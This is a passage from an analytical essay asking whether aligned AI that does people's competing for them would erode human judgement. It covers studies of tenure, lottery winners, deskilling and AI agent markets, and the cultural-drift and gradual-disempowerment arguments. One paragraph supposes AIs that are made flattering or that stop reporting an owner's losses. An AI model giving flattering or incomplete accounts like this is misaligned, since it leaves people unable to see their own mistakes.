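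Their choices did not obviously get worse either. According to Krause, Rhodes and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Parenting and Children*, parents who received $1,000 a month spent more on their children and reported supervising them more closely. Recipients' political views hardly changed, according to a summary of another paper on the economist Sarah Miller's page *New Research*, though there was some evidence that they came to see work as more important. Caplan argues that political mistakes already do a voter almost no harm, so if a little security made people careless about what they believe, it would likely show in their political opinions, although stable opinions can still be inaccurate.

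Other trials have had different results for employment. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026), published by the American Enterprise Institute, covers 30 randomised trials with employment results, in which payments raised the share of people with a job by an average of 0.8 percentage points. The Economic Security Project, which campaigns for such payments, looked at more than 40 programmes in *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026) and concluded that cash strengthens employment. Many of the programmes were small, and people can keep their jobs while working fewer hours, so these results don't necessarily contradict those of Vivalt and colleagues. None of them suggests that a modest secure income makes people give up work in large numbers.

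However, $1,000 a month for three years gives only weak protection from competition. Few recipients could have lived on it comfortably, and all of them knew it would end. A 30-year-old who let her skills decline would have faced the consequences at 33. Large lottery prizes offer more lasting security, but a winner can still lose the money through bad investments, whereas someone whose AI competes for them could not lose a fortune that way.

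### Professors who cannot easily lose their jobs

Tenure protects people whose main work is thinking. A young American professor usually has several years to build a record before the university either makes the job permanent or ends it. Supporters argue that permanent jobs let professors try bold ideas that may fail.

Brogaard, Engelberg and Van Wesep (2018), in *Do Economists Swing for the Fences after Tenure?*, studied the publications of everyone who passed through the 50 leading economics and finance departments between 1996 and 2014. The number of papers they published each year fell by about 30 percent in the two years after tenure and by a further 15 percent over the next eight. The number of "home runs", the papers other researchers cited most, also fell by 30 percent in the first two years, and by another 35 percent after that.

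If economists had been taking more risks, both their successes and their failures should have become more common. Instead, highly cited papers became rarer while the number of poorly cited papers rose, which looks more like a decline in quality. But this test can miss some kinds of risk. An economist who spends six years on a hard problem and fails may publish nothing about it, and would then look the same in these records as one who had stopped trying.

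Economists may also be unusual. *Tenure and Research Trajectories* (Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) followed 12,611 academics in 15 fields for five years on either side of tenure. In every field, output rose steeply before tenure and peaked around the decision. Afterwards it fell in business, economics, mathematics, sociology and political science, but stayed high in fields that rely on laboratories, such as biology and chemistry. Hardly anyone in any field stopped publishing.

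Laboratory scientists depend on grants and lead teams of students and junior researchers who need publications of their own. A tenured biologist who stops producing results keeps her salary but may lose her laboratory. A mathematician needs little more than an office, so tenure removes more of the pressure on him. This would explain the difference between the fields, though Tripodi and colleagues didn't test it directly. The difference can't be due to laboratory heads adding their names to their students' work, because the pattern also held for papers on which they were the lead author.

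After tenure, about two-thirds of the academics took up at least one new topic, and nearly all of them also continued an old one. Their papers increasingly combined ideas in unusual ways, but fewer were hits, meaning papers in the top 5 percent for citations in their subfield and year. Among academics who took up a new topic, papers on it were more likely to be hits than the papers they still wrote on old topics. So exploring was not obviously a mistake, and some of them may have moved on because there was less left to discover in their earlier subjects.

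At least part of the fall in hits could have happened even if tenure didn't change anyone. Suppose each young researcher has a one-in-five chance of writing a hit paper in the five years before the tenure decision, and universities keep only those who do. Everyone who gets tenure will have written a hit in those five years, but if their chances stay the same, only about one in five will write another in the next five. Real universities choose less crudely, but they favour people who have recently done well, and some of that success is luck.

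Tripodi and colleagues compared these professors with people from similar doctoral programmes who had not received tenure, had moved to Europe or had joined government laboratories. The comparison groups' output changed smoothly, without the sharp break that appears at tenure, so ageing is unlikely to explain the break. The comparisons don't rule out luck, because unlike the tenured professors, the comparison groups had not been selected for recent success at that point in their careers. Tripodi and colleagues do not claim that tenure caused the changes.

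A fall in output after tenure is also hard to judge because the years before tenure are unusual. A researcher who knows her next paper may decide her career has reason to work unsustainable hours and choose safe projects she can finish in time. Being more relaxed afterwards may lead her to write fewer papers but make some better decisions.

### How close these people come

| Shield | What changed | What did not | How close to an AI-buffered person |
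|---|---|---|---|
| State pension | Memory, but studies disagree about the direction | White-collar workers' scores, in the study of early-retirement offers | Fairly close on income, but people also stop working and are growing old |
| Inherited top job | Company profits fell | Competition between the company and its rivals | Distant: the heir must still compete |
| Swedish lottery prize | Earnings fell modestly, and some people bought their first shares | Most of what winners would have earned, and how likely existing shareholders were to own shares | Close for the largest prizes, except that winners can lose the money |
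| Guaranteed income for three years | Other income fell, and parents spent more on children | Degrees, physical health and most political views | Distant: the payments were small and temporary |
| Academic tenure | Research became more novel and produced fewer hits | Output in laboratory fields | Partial: the salary is safe, but grants and reputation are not |

Security made people work less in several of these cases, usually by a modest amount. Heirs ran their companies worse, but probably in large part because of how they got the job. There is little sign that secure people's judgment got worse, mainly because hardly any of the researchers tested it. They could have used the forecast errors and consistency scores that economists use elsewhere. Researchers could still use these measures to test lottery winners and other lottery players now and again in ten years.

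Such a test would still not show what happens when everyone is protected. All these people lived among others who had to compete for a living, and they could rely on those people's judgement. A lottery winner can ask a working accountant whether an investment is sound, and the accountant will lose clients if her advice is bad enough. A pensioner hears about new technology from a daughter who needs it for her job. Even a tenured economist has to satisfy editors whose journals compete for good work. If everyone's AI did their competing, a person who had grown careless would be surrounded by others in the same position, so the effects might be worse than any found in these studies.

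The effects might also be milder if most people stopped working. Some of the harm of stopping work may come from having friends who are busy all day and living in a society that respects people for their jobs. A pensioner whose neighbours were all free during the day would have more company, and might find it easier to keep thinking about difficult things.

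## What an AI that competes for you would remove

A lottery winner still has to manage her own money, and she can lose it. An AI could take over managing the money too. The more it does without her, the less competition would discipline her decisions.

### From advice to acting alone

Suppose a woman is selling her house. An AI that advises might warn her that an offer of $480,000 is low, but she answers the buyer herself. An AI that acts with approval bargains with the buyer and brings her a contract to sign. An AI that acts alone sells the house and may tell her later. Only an AI that acts alone can fully protect her from competition, because if she has the last word, she can still overrule good advice and lose money.

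Shoppers mostly still make the final decision themselves. According to Wahba (2026), in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*, 54 percent of adults had used AI for at least one shopping task by November 2026, but only 23 percent trusted it to handle transactions for them. They had some reason for caution. When Visa sent 22 AI agents to buy a television, a laptop and a hair appliance, only 57 percent of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion. Many agents misunderstood what the shopper wanted or didn't ask the right questions, such as whether the television had to work for games. OpenAI's new Wallet lets an agent pay within limits the user sets, which is between acting with approval and acting alone.

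Programmers already delegate more. New users of Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming agent, let it work without approving each step in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users do so more often, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. But writing a program or buying a laptop is a much smaller task than earning someone's living and defending everything they own.

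### What happens to each mechanism

An adviser leaves the house seller's motive intact, since a bad sale still costs her money. Approval weakens it. Suppose one in 100 of the contracts her AI brings her contains a mistake that would cost her $200, and ten minutes of careful reading catches half of these mistakes. Each reading then saves her, on average,

1/100 × 1/2 × $200 = $1

A person whose AI competes for her will probably stop reading contracts. Given her goals, that is a good decision, as it was for the monopolist that bought a cheap inflation forecast. If the AI acts alone, she gains nothing by thinking about contracts. She still has a reason to think about what to use the money for, because she can waste it even if the AI earned it.

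Comparison changes, because a person with an AI is like an owner judging a manager. She needn't worry that an aligned AI is lazy, but it may be bad at its job. To find out, she would have to see how other people's AIs had done. Their results would tell her little about her own judgement, because a neighbour who grows richer than she does may just have a better AI.

Feedback goes mainly to whoever makes the decisions. A seller whose AI only advises her sees whether the sale went well, though she may not know whether she or the AI deserves the credit. If the AI acts alone, it finds out which buyers back out and which repairs raise the price, and she learns this only if the AI tells her.

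Selection would continue, but it would favour different people. If some AIs are better than others, the owners of the better ones gain at everyone else's expense. Choosing a good AI may take judgement at first, so careful people could get a lasting advantage from one early decision. If all the AIs are equally good, how much people spend matters most. Suppose two people each have $1 million that grows by 5 percent a year. One spends all of the growth, and the other spends only 2 percent of her fortune each year. After 24 years the saver, who could easily be Christiano's Alice, owns about twice as much as the spender, even if she has never thought about what the money is for.

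### A market where AI agents did the bargaining

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes an experiment in December 2025 in which AI agents traded the belongings of Anthropic employees. Each of the 69 volunteers from the company's San Francisco office received a budget of $100. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how they wanted to bargain. Each person's agent then spent a week posting offers, haggling and closing deals. The agents never asked the volunteers to approve a deal, though the sums were small.

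Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller, weaker model. The employees didn't know that the models differed or which market was real. In the real one, where every agent used Opus, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees met afterwards to exchange the goods.

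People did better when Opus represented them. They completed about two more deals. Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more on average and paid $2.45 less when buying, in markets where the median price was $12 and the mean was about $20. One seller's broken folding bicycle went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. The average price differences may slightly exaggerate Opus's bargaining skill if it was also better at finding promising deals.

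The employees hardly noticed. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant a deal was fair to both sides, they gave Opus's deals an average of 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. They also ranked the four sets of purchases and sales their agents had made. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's result and 11 preferred Haiku's. If the model had made no difference to their preferences, a split at least that uneven would still happen about a third of the time.

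People with weaker agents therefore lost money without noticing. A price of $38 for a broken bicycle seems reasonable to someone who doesn't know that a better agent could have got $65. Even when the employees could compare all four results, each set contained different goods, so a few lost dollars would have been easy to miss. In a larger market, someone with a weak AI could keep losing money this way and never look for a better one.

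Employees' instructions about bargaining made little difference either. Those who told their agents to haggle hard did not sell more items or pay lower prices, and they had no clear advantage as sellers once Anthropic accounted for their higher asking prices. Christiano expected the owner's contribution to competition to become negligible, and this is a small early sign of that. But owners still had something to contribute. One agent bought its owner the same snowboard he already had, a mistake he would have caught if it had asked him.

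The volunteers worked for the company that made the agents, so they may have trusted the agents more than most people would. The stakes were also low, and someone who would ignore a loss of $2.50 on a lamp might check carefully before letting an AI sell her house. No companies in the market were trying to exploit other people's agents, so it provides little evidence of how well an AI could defend its owner.

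### Skills that fade and skills that never form

If an AI does the work, an experienced person may forget how to do it, and a beginner may never learn. The best-known evidence of forgetting comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches a patient's bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), 19 experienced Polish doctors began using an AI that marked possible growths on the screen but was available only on some days. In examinations without AI, they found adenomas in 28.4 percent of patients in the three months before it arrived and 22.4 percent in the three months after.

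The patients in the second period were somewhat younger and more often male, but adjusting for age and sex did not remove the difference. It may still have come from the doctors relaxing, the season, or some other change in the patients. For those reasons, *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on medical reasoning, treats the result as an early signal.

A later trial in Norway, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such decline. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after their use of AI. The AI helped inexperienced doctors find more growths while they were using it. Once it was gone, neither they nor the experienced doctors did significantly better or worse than at the start. An editorial on another study of AI in colonoscopy is titled *Long-term learning and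 not deskilling*. The Polish doctors still had AI on other days, so they may have got used to searching less hard, while the Norwegian doctors had to manage without it. If that explains the different results, the Polish doctors became less vigilant but kept their skill, though neither study tested this.

The evidence about beginners is stronger because it comes from randomised trials. In one that Hamsa Bastani and colleagues published in 2025, nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey practised mathematics. One group had a chatbot much like ChatGPT, another had an AI tutor designed to guide them with hints, and a third had no AI, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) reports that the chatbot raised grades in practice sessions by 48 percent but lowered them by 17 percent in a later exam without AI. The tutor also raised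 practice grades, without the same loss in the exam. So the harm depended on how the AI helped, and teachers could prevent most of it by having the AI give hints.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, found a similar loss among professional programmers. They asked 52 of them, mostly junior, to learn an unfamiliar programming library, half with AI help. In a quiz soon afterwards, those who had used AI scored 50 percent and the others 67 percent. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill they would most need to check an AI's work. Anthropic, summarising the trial, suggests that the programmers without AI learned this skill by making and fixing more mistakes.

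Using AI did not always prevent learning. Groups of programmers who asked it to explain concepts, or questioned it about the code it had written, averaged at least 65 percent, while groups who let it write or fix most of their code averaged below 40. Each group had only two to seven people, and the programmers chose how to use the AI. Those who asked for explanations may have been more curious and would have learned more anyway.

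### Losing skill or losing motive

A person who has lost a skill may try hard and still fail, and needs practice, whereas someone who has lost the motive may not try at all and needs a reason to. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tried to observe both losses in randomised experiments on 1,222 people, reported in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*.

In the first experiment, some people solved 12 fraction problems using an AI that could give them the answers, while others solved the same problems alone. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems. People could skip any problem, and a wrong answer carried no penalty, so skipping was a sign that someone had stopped trying. People who had used the AI skipped 20 percent of the final problems, compared with 11 percent for the others.

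In this comparison, the researchers excluded people who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but someone who couldn't do fractions could avoid exclusion by asking the AI. So they began a second, larger experiment by testing everyone without AI. AI use still reduced the number of correct answers, but by much less, and the difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance.

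| Performance without AI | No previous AI help | After AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers' quiz score (Shen and Tamkin) | 67% | 50% |
| Fraction problems solved, first experiment (Liu and colleagues) | 74% | 57% |
| Fraction problems solved, second experiment | 77% | 71% |
| Fraction problems skipped, first experiment | 11% | 20% |
| Fraction problems skipped, second experiment | 7% | 10% |
| Examinations finding a growth of at least 5 mm, experienced Norwegian doctors (Pedersen and colleagues) | 28.3% | 27.2% |
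| The same, inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 36.3% |

In the second experiment, 61 percent of the people with AI reported using it mainly to get answers. They later skipped 13 percent of the problems, while those who had asked for hints or clarification skipped 5 percent. The two groups had done about equally well at the start, but people chose how to use the AI, so some other difference between the groups might explain the gap. Skipping is also an imperfect measure of motivation, because people with less practice have more reason to give up.

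Liu and colleagues paid everyone the same amount however many problems they solved. Neither group had anything to lose, so protection from the consequences of error can't explain the difference between them. People who are used to quick answers may become less persistent even when their income is at risk.

Yao describes two studies that fit this distinction. In one, recruiters with a high-quality AI tool paid less attention, deferred to it and stopped improving, which looks mostly like a loss of motive. In the other, patent lawyers did a task without AI after a three-month experiment. Senior lawyers who had used AI during the experiment did better than those who had not. Junior lawyers who had used it did no better on average, but more of them did either very well or very badly. AI seems to have helped some juniors learn and replaced learning for others.

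For someone whose AI competes for her, the two kinds of loss would probably reinforce each other. She has no financial reason to practise, and the longer she goes without practice, the harder it becomes to start again. Forgetting how to sell a house does her no harm if an AI always does it better. It would matter if she also got worse at deciding what to aim for, but none of these experiments measured that.

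### When advice replaces learning

People learn partly from what others have learned, so letting an AI do the thinking could leave everyone knowing less, even when each decision to do so is sensible. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models this problem. In the model, a good decision needs both general knowledge, which everyone can share, and knowledge of one's own situation. For example, an investor needs to know how bonds and shares work and how much risk she can afford to take.

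When she studies for her own decision, she gains both kinds of knowledge and adds a little to what everyone else knows, for example when a programmer fixes a bug and posts the solution online. She gets no reward for helping others, so she considers only her own benefit when deciding how much to study. General knowledge gradually goes out of date unless people keep adding to it.

In a simple version, let *G* be the chance that she gets the general question right and *S* the chance that she gets the personal one right. Each is worthless without the other, so her expected payoff is

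*G* × *S* − the cost of studying

Suppose *G* is 0.8, and studying raises *S* from 0.4 to 0.7 but subtracts 0.1 from her payoff. Her payoff is 0.32 if she doesn't study and 0.46 if she does, so she studies. Then an AI offers personal advice so good that *S* is 0.85 without study and 0.9 with it. Her payoff is now 0.68 if she doesn't study and 0.62 if she does, so she stops studying and is much better off than before.

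Everyone else stops studying too, and general knowledge declines. When *G* has fallen to 0.5, her payoff is 0.5 × 0.85, or about 0.43, which is less than she had before the AI arrived. She still won't start studying again, because she would now gain only 0.5 × 0.05, or 0.025, and lose 0.1.

In the model, AI replaces learning when it tells each person what to do, but supports it by helping people share what they know. If an AI raises general knowledge, *G*, from 0.8 to 0.95 and gives no personal advice, the benefit of studying rises from 0.24 to 0.285.

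The harm depends on how strongly people respond to a smaller reward for studying. If a 1 percent fall in the reward cuts their effort by less than 4 percent, general knowledge settles at a lower level, but if it cuts effort by more than that, general knowledge can disappear once the advice is accurate enough. In both cases, more accurate advice may help people at first but eventually harms them. Acemoglu and colleagues show that deliberately making the advice less precise could prevent the collapse.

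The most extreme result depends on assumptions that may be wrong. In the model, personal advice has no value without general knowledge, and in the basic version AI adds nothing to general knowledge. When the model lets AI produce some new knowledge, a collapse no longer destroys all general knowledge. This milder version seems more realistic, because AI already helps scientists design proteins. People now ask and answer fewer questions on the programming site Stack Overflow, apparently because they ask AI instead, which is some evidence for the model's underlying mechanism.

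Nobody in this model is protected from competition. People bear the full consequences of their mistakes and still stop learning, because good advice makes learning less useful. An AI that only advises could therefore weaken a community's knowledge long before anyone has an AI that acts on its own. The same thing could happen when people choose what to value, although the model doesn't cover that. If an AI tells each person which cause would suit her, fewer people may work out arguments that others could use, and Wei Dai has questioned what would still motivate people to discuss their values.

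### An AI that reports mistakes

In a market, people often discover a mistake late, without an explanation, and can't easily separate it from luck. An aligned AI could give them better feedback. Suppose the house seller writes down what she expects before each of 40 decisions, and her AI compares these forecasts with what happened. It might show her that she overestimates prices by 8 percent on average, which she could hardly learn from one disappointing sale. It could also tell her how an offer she had wanted to refuse turned out. And it could explain mistakes that people don't correct just by trying harder, like those in the cancer-test problem.

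Several studies suggest that this kind of help works. Yao cites one in which software that gave students feedback instead of answers improved their skills more than other kinds of support did. Chess players who trained with computers gained about 11 rating points a year, with most of the gains among weaker players. In a small study, *AI Cosmos* (2026), learners using an AI built for practice gained about half a standard deviation more than those using a plain assistant, though the true advantage could be much smaller. The practice AI's advantage over an AI acting as a teacher could have been due to chance.

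These studies compare AI with other ways of teaching, and none compares an AI's reports with the experience of losing money. Most of the people in them had also come to learn. A trader can ask an AI to stop mentioning her losses, which she can't do with the market, and an aligned AI would probably agree. Companies that compete to sell AIs could also make them flattering, just as New York garages passed dirty cars to keep their customers.

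Under a useful design, she would therefore agree in advance to record her own judgement before seeing the AI's, get a report on her errors at fixed times, and sometimes decide without help. Another person might see the results too, so that she couldn't quietly ignore them. This could work well for Bob's neighbours, whose false beliefs are about matters of fact. It would do less for Alice, because no later event can show that she was wrong not to care. An AI could still tell her what her money might do.

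Tests without AI might help to ensure that people who use such a system still learn. Yao studied 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, between 2018 and 2025. Users whose practice looked more like AI-assisted work improved more slowly, except among those who had reached elite contests that ban AI. Yao suggests that the qualifying rounds select people who use AI to help them practise rather than to do the work for them. That would be a selection effect, and it doesn't show that facing such a test makes anyone practise better. Yao also had to infer AI use from patterns such as solving more problems at the first attempt, which skill alone could produce.

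A direct experiment would randomly assign people to three groups. In the first two, AI agents would manage real money for them. The first group would see only their balance, while the second would also get reports on their own forecasts. The third group would manage the money themselves and bear the losses. After a year, researchers could give everyone new problems to solve without AI and compare the groups' forecast errors and the consistency of their choices. Offering half of each group a reward for accuracy would help show whether those who did badly had lost the skill or had only stopped trying.

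## The argument that protected people would come to judge badly, premise by premise

An experiment like that would show what a year of protection does to people. Those who worry most about protection are thinking of decades or centuries, and their worry rests on an argument with four premises:

1. Competition is part of what keeps human judgement sound.
2. Aligned AI would remove that competition for the people it serves.
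3. Nothing else would replace it.
4. The resulting errors would last and would matter, because people with badly judged aims would keep their resources and could make those aims permanent.

Neither Christiano nor Dai sets the argument out this way, but doing so helps show where they disagree. The conclusion needs all four premises. Someone who gives the first a 70 percent chance, and each later one a 70 percent chance if those before it are true, should give the conclusion a 24 percent chance (0.7⁴), which is still a large chance of a very large loss.

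### Competition and sound judgement

The first premise looks fairly weak for individuals. Fear of losing to a rival made managers cut waste, but competition did little to correct football coaches' tactics or New Zealand managers' beliefs about inflation.

Dai's version of the premise is about whole societies, and it could be true even if competition never taught any individual to think better. Commenting on Christiano's essay, Dai asked whether human deliberation had come this far only because of competition. Today's standards for weighing evidence and arguments came from the European Enlightenment. Dai thinks they spread largely because Europeans conquered other societies, or because those societies adopted them to avoid conquest or to become as rich as Europe. Dai also thinks that societies can quickly slide back without that pressure, and that nobody knows how to prevent this.

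Dai compares beliefs to clothes, because people hold some beliefs partly to show what kind of person they are. Standards of reasoning can therefore change as fashions do, without anyone intending to make them better or worse. In the past, a group that happened on good standards would gain influence and spread them. If a group's standards stopped affecting its influence, nothing obvious would favour good changes over bad ones. New technology can also upset people's habits unintentionally, and Dai gives cable news and social media as recent examples.

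Christiano replied that he and Dai differed mainly about how many people go wrong. Competition is a useful way to reduce those people's influence if there are only a few of them, but if nearly everyone goes wrong, progress may be impossible without it. In the bleakest case, everyone eventually goes wrong, and humanity has to keep splitting into groups so that some can outlast the rest.

He also saw little evidence that societies slide back permanently. Dai agreed there was no direct evidence, since nobody can see the far future, but thought standards were already falling badly. In local policy discussions, people had begun to weigh arguments by the speaker's race and sex. Several people close to Dai were certain that hacked voting machines had stolen the 2020 American election. One of them, whom Dai had once thought sensible enough to trust with a lot of money, feared that a COVID vaccine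 would kill Dai.

These examples are awkward for the first premise, because they come from a world in which most people still have to compete for a living. A person can evidently be good with money and badly wrong about vaccines. Dai could answer that competition between societies takes generations, so it would never have corrected one person's view of an election. But then the case depends on history, which is hard to interpret. *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, by an essayist who interviewed Robin Hanson, suggests that by 1870 every nation state had realised that Britain was winning and copied whatever the British did. That would explain why people around the world wear suits, play golf and grow lawns. If a country took up lawns and experimental science in the same decade, its later success would not show which of them had helped.

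### Hanson's theory of cultural drift

Hanson goes into more detail than Dai on the idea that selection keeps whole cultures sound. In *Our Big Oops*, he starts from the view that humans owe their success to copying one another. Copying produces good habits only if there are many different cultures and the bad ones disappear quickly enough. How quickly they must disappear depends on how fast cultures change at random and how fast their surroundings change.

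By Hanson's account, these conditions held three hundred years ago. The world had hundreds of thousands of largely separate peasant cultures, and war, famine or disease soon let neighbours replace any that went wrong. The population took about a thousand years to double, so customs that suited one generation usually suited the next. Since then, these cultures have merged into a few hundred national ones and then, he thinks, into a single culture that elites share across the world. That culture changes fast because its members admire activists who set out to change it. The world economy now doubles in less than twenty years, and cultures hardly ever die.

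Hanson thinks technology and business practice still improve at record speed, because one person can try a new tool or a new way of running a shop. But he sees a decline in norms that people can hardly change alone, such as what earns respect or how many children a couple should have. He considers falling birth rates the clearest sign of drift, and suspects that rising mental illness and excessive regulation are others.

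To see how selection could limit drift, suppose each generation's norms move one unit in a random direction. Where selection operates, it removes a tenth of the distance between the norms and whatever works best before each move.

| Generations | Typical distance with selection | Typical distance without selection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 2.3 | 10.0 |

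Selection has a large effect over a hundred generations but almost none over two. Christiano imagined people having ten years or more to deliberate, perhaps as much as a generation, and wasn't sure they would get even that. Random drift would barely have started by then. Cultural change could matter sooner if AI made it much faster, or if it were not random. Hanson also expects some predictable backsliding towards the laziness, selfishness and short-sightedness that he thinks earlier cultures had learned to restrain.

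Hanson gives a reason to expect decisions about ends to go especially badly. In *Abstraction Worsens Drift*, he points out that people often have to infer abstract values from what others do, and that each person infers something slightly different. A girl can closely copy the way her parents plant beans, but when she sees them lend money to a neighbour, she may conclude that they value kindness, loyalty or a good reputation. Hanson thinks modern people increasingly work out the details of life for themselves and inherit only their most abstract goals. An AI-buffered person would be an extreme case, because her AI would handle the details and leave her with the goals that people copy least reliably.

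### Firms as a faster example

Cultures change too slowly for most people to see them going wrong, so Hanson (2025) compares them to firms. Most firms die within about five years, and the biggest stay in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, for only about twenty. Tangible assets such as buildings and machines make up about a tenth of these companies' market value, and Hanson attributes the rest to their cultures, "the way we do things around here". Chief executives try to stop cultural decay with programmes that take about five years, and they admit that about two-thirds of these fail. Hanson concludes that firms' cultures improve on average only because bad firms die and new firms copy the better ones.

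Some of these figures have other explanations. A company's value beyond its buildings and machines includes its patents, brands, software and expected profits as well as its culture. Companies join the index after doing unusually well, partly through luck, so many would drop out even if their cultures never changed. Hanson himself makes a similar point about couples, who get together when things are going unusually well between them, so most later changes are for the worse.

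The iron ore mines are also evidence against the claim that only selection improves firms, because mines that stayed open loosened their work rules, a clear case of "the way we do things around here". Hanson could reply that the mines changed only because they were about to close, so the threat of selection still caused the change. But the threat worked because people at the mines knew what was wrong and could see the danger, and people in a drifting culture may do neither.

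### Objections to the theory

*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, written by a listener to a talk Hanson gave in 2024, raises a more basic difficulty. Hanson expects insular religious groups with large families, such as the Amish and the Haredim (strictly Orthodox Jews), to dominate the world within a few centuries. A group of 250,000 people that doubles every twenty years would number about 8 billion after 300 years. But if a poorly adapted culture dies out and a better adapted one replaces it, selection is working as it should. The listener shares Hanson's dislike of losing liberal values and technology, but points out that one can dislike this without any theory of evolution.

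In *Our Big Oops*, Hanson answers that lineages with maladaptive behaviour disappear, so anyone who wants to achieve something through distant descendants needs the lineage to survive. That makes survival useful for many aims, but not a sign of good judgement. Hanson himself says that differences in birth rates are now the main kind of selection cultures face. These differences favour groups that have many children and stop them from leaving, whatever those groups believe about medicine or history.

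Hanson even expects selection to destroy the search for truth, which selection protects according to the first premise. His interviewer reports that Hanson treats this search as sacred but thinks people will very probably abandon it as innovation falls and poverty returns. The interviewer doubts this, because knowing the truth is useful enough for people to keep looking for it, and suggests that something like monasteries could preserve the habit if necessary. The interviewer's view implies that truth-seeking needs less protection than Dai fears, while Hanson's implies that harsh competition is a poor way to protect it.

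The interviewer finds the forecast of falling innovation the weakest part of the theory. Hanson relies on economic models in which fewer people produce fewer ideas, but Charles Jones, whose model he cites, wrote that its results were not a forecast. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who study cultural evolution, think that formal education and scientific institutions have made progress much less dependent on population size. Hanson thinks Boyd doesn't know the relevant economic research. He accepts that machines could keep innovation going if human-level AI became cheap enough in time. AI already does some research. The interviewer still agrees with Hanson that the dominant culture is badly adapted and getting worse.

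### Winning and being right

Unlike people, firms also have an outside measure of success. A firm that loses money year after year has probably made bad decisions, whatever its managers believe. A person who chooses the wrong purpose for a fortune has no comparable way to find out, and seeing her views win in competition would not show whether she had chosen well.

Suppose two communities disagree about farming and about ethics, and exactly one of them is right about each. Being right about farming gives a community a 70 percent chance of outgrowing the other, while being right about ethics makes no difference. An observer who starts out undecided on both questions and then sees one community outgrow the other should become 70 percent confident in the winner's farming but stay at 50 percent on its ethics. If the right ethics made a community more generous, and so reduced its chance of winning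 to 40 percent, her confidence in the winner's ethics should fall to 40 percent.

Approval in hindsight isn't a much better measure. A reader of *Abstraction Worsens Drift* asked whether drift might be good. Women voting or a black president would have horrified most people in 1500, and few people now wish that culture had stopped changing then. But the people who approve of these changes got their values from them, and might have approved just as much of a different outcome. The arguments that persuaded people along the way are better evidence that the changes were improvements. Judging those arguments requires deliberation, which Christiano wanted to protect from competition.

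It is also unclear which values competition favours. In *Can goodness compete?* (2025), Carlsmith discussed the fear that competition eventually rewards whatever is best at gaining power, so that people who care about anything else fall behind because they spend resources on it. The AI researcher Beren Millidge was more hopeful in a December 2025 talk. He argued, in effect, that human values arose under competition, and that competition among AI systems might also lead to cooperation and to values that people would recognise.

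Both could be right about different kinds of competition. Honest people do better when the same parties meet repeatedly and can refuse to deal with a cheat. People who hold back lose when a valuable resource goes to whoever grabs it first. Competition doesn't test whether an aim is worth having in either case. Someone who values honesty because honest traders prosper hasn't learned whether to be honest when cheating would be more profitable.

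The first premise is therefore most plausible for beliefs about how the world works, such as which crops will grow. An AI could check many of these beliefs for its owner, so protection from competition might harm her less than the argument suggests.

### Whether AI would take competition away

The case for the second premise is that an owner gains by leaving bargaining and investing to an AI that does both better. In Anthropic's experimental market, owners' instructions about how hard to bargain already made little difference.

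One commenter on Christiano's essay doubted that owners could stay out of the competition for long. An aligned AI follows its owner's intentions, which gives her rivals a reason to try to change those intentions. Competition also creates situations that nobody has anticipated. Suppose a rival proposes to merge the two fortunes permanently, on terms that expire tonight. If she has never considered anything like this, her AI can't infer what she wants and has to ask. She must then settle a question about her deepest aims in the middle of a conflict. The commenter expected such questions to multiply until owners were overwhelmed.

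Another commenter feared that persuasion might become so powerful that nobody could tell whether a stranger, or a stranger's AI, was arguing in good faith. Small groups of people who trusted each other could still think together, but outsiders would be afraid to listen to what the groups had learned.

If these commenters are right, AI would remove less competition than the premise assumes. People's judgement could still get worse, because the remaining competition would mostly reward being persuasive, and those who best resisted persuasion might simply be stubborn.

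Jan Kulveit and co-authors raise a different challenge in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people to work, pay taxes, fight and take part. As AI takes over these roles, institutions will have less reason to serve them, and people could gradually lose influence even if no AI rebelled. A government funded mainly by oil has less need to keep its taxpayers content, and one funded mainly by taxes on AI companies could be in the same position.

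This is also an argument about lost discipline, but the discipline is on institutions, which neglect people once they no longer need them. The argument about protected people assumes that they keep their power and use it badly. If Kulveit and co-authors are right, the second premise may be false for most people, because their property would not stay safe long enough to make them careless. Once a person's rights have eroded so far that her AI has nothing left to defend, she is no longer AI-buffered.

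One problem could lead to the other. People who had stopped paying attention might not notice that a court or a parliament no longer served them, or might vote away the laws that protected their property. The two problems still need different remedies. Stronger property rights would help people whom institutions were abandoning, but not Bob's community, which could waste its wealth even if its property were secure.

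### What else could keep people thinking

Dai also asked what would motivate people to discuss anything seriously once AI assistants competed for them. Much of what people now think and say is meant to show that they are clever, loyal or successful, which helps them win jobs, allies and partners. A young lawyer may read about tax policy partly to impress senior colleagues. If her AI earns her living, she has less reason to read about it.

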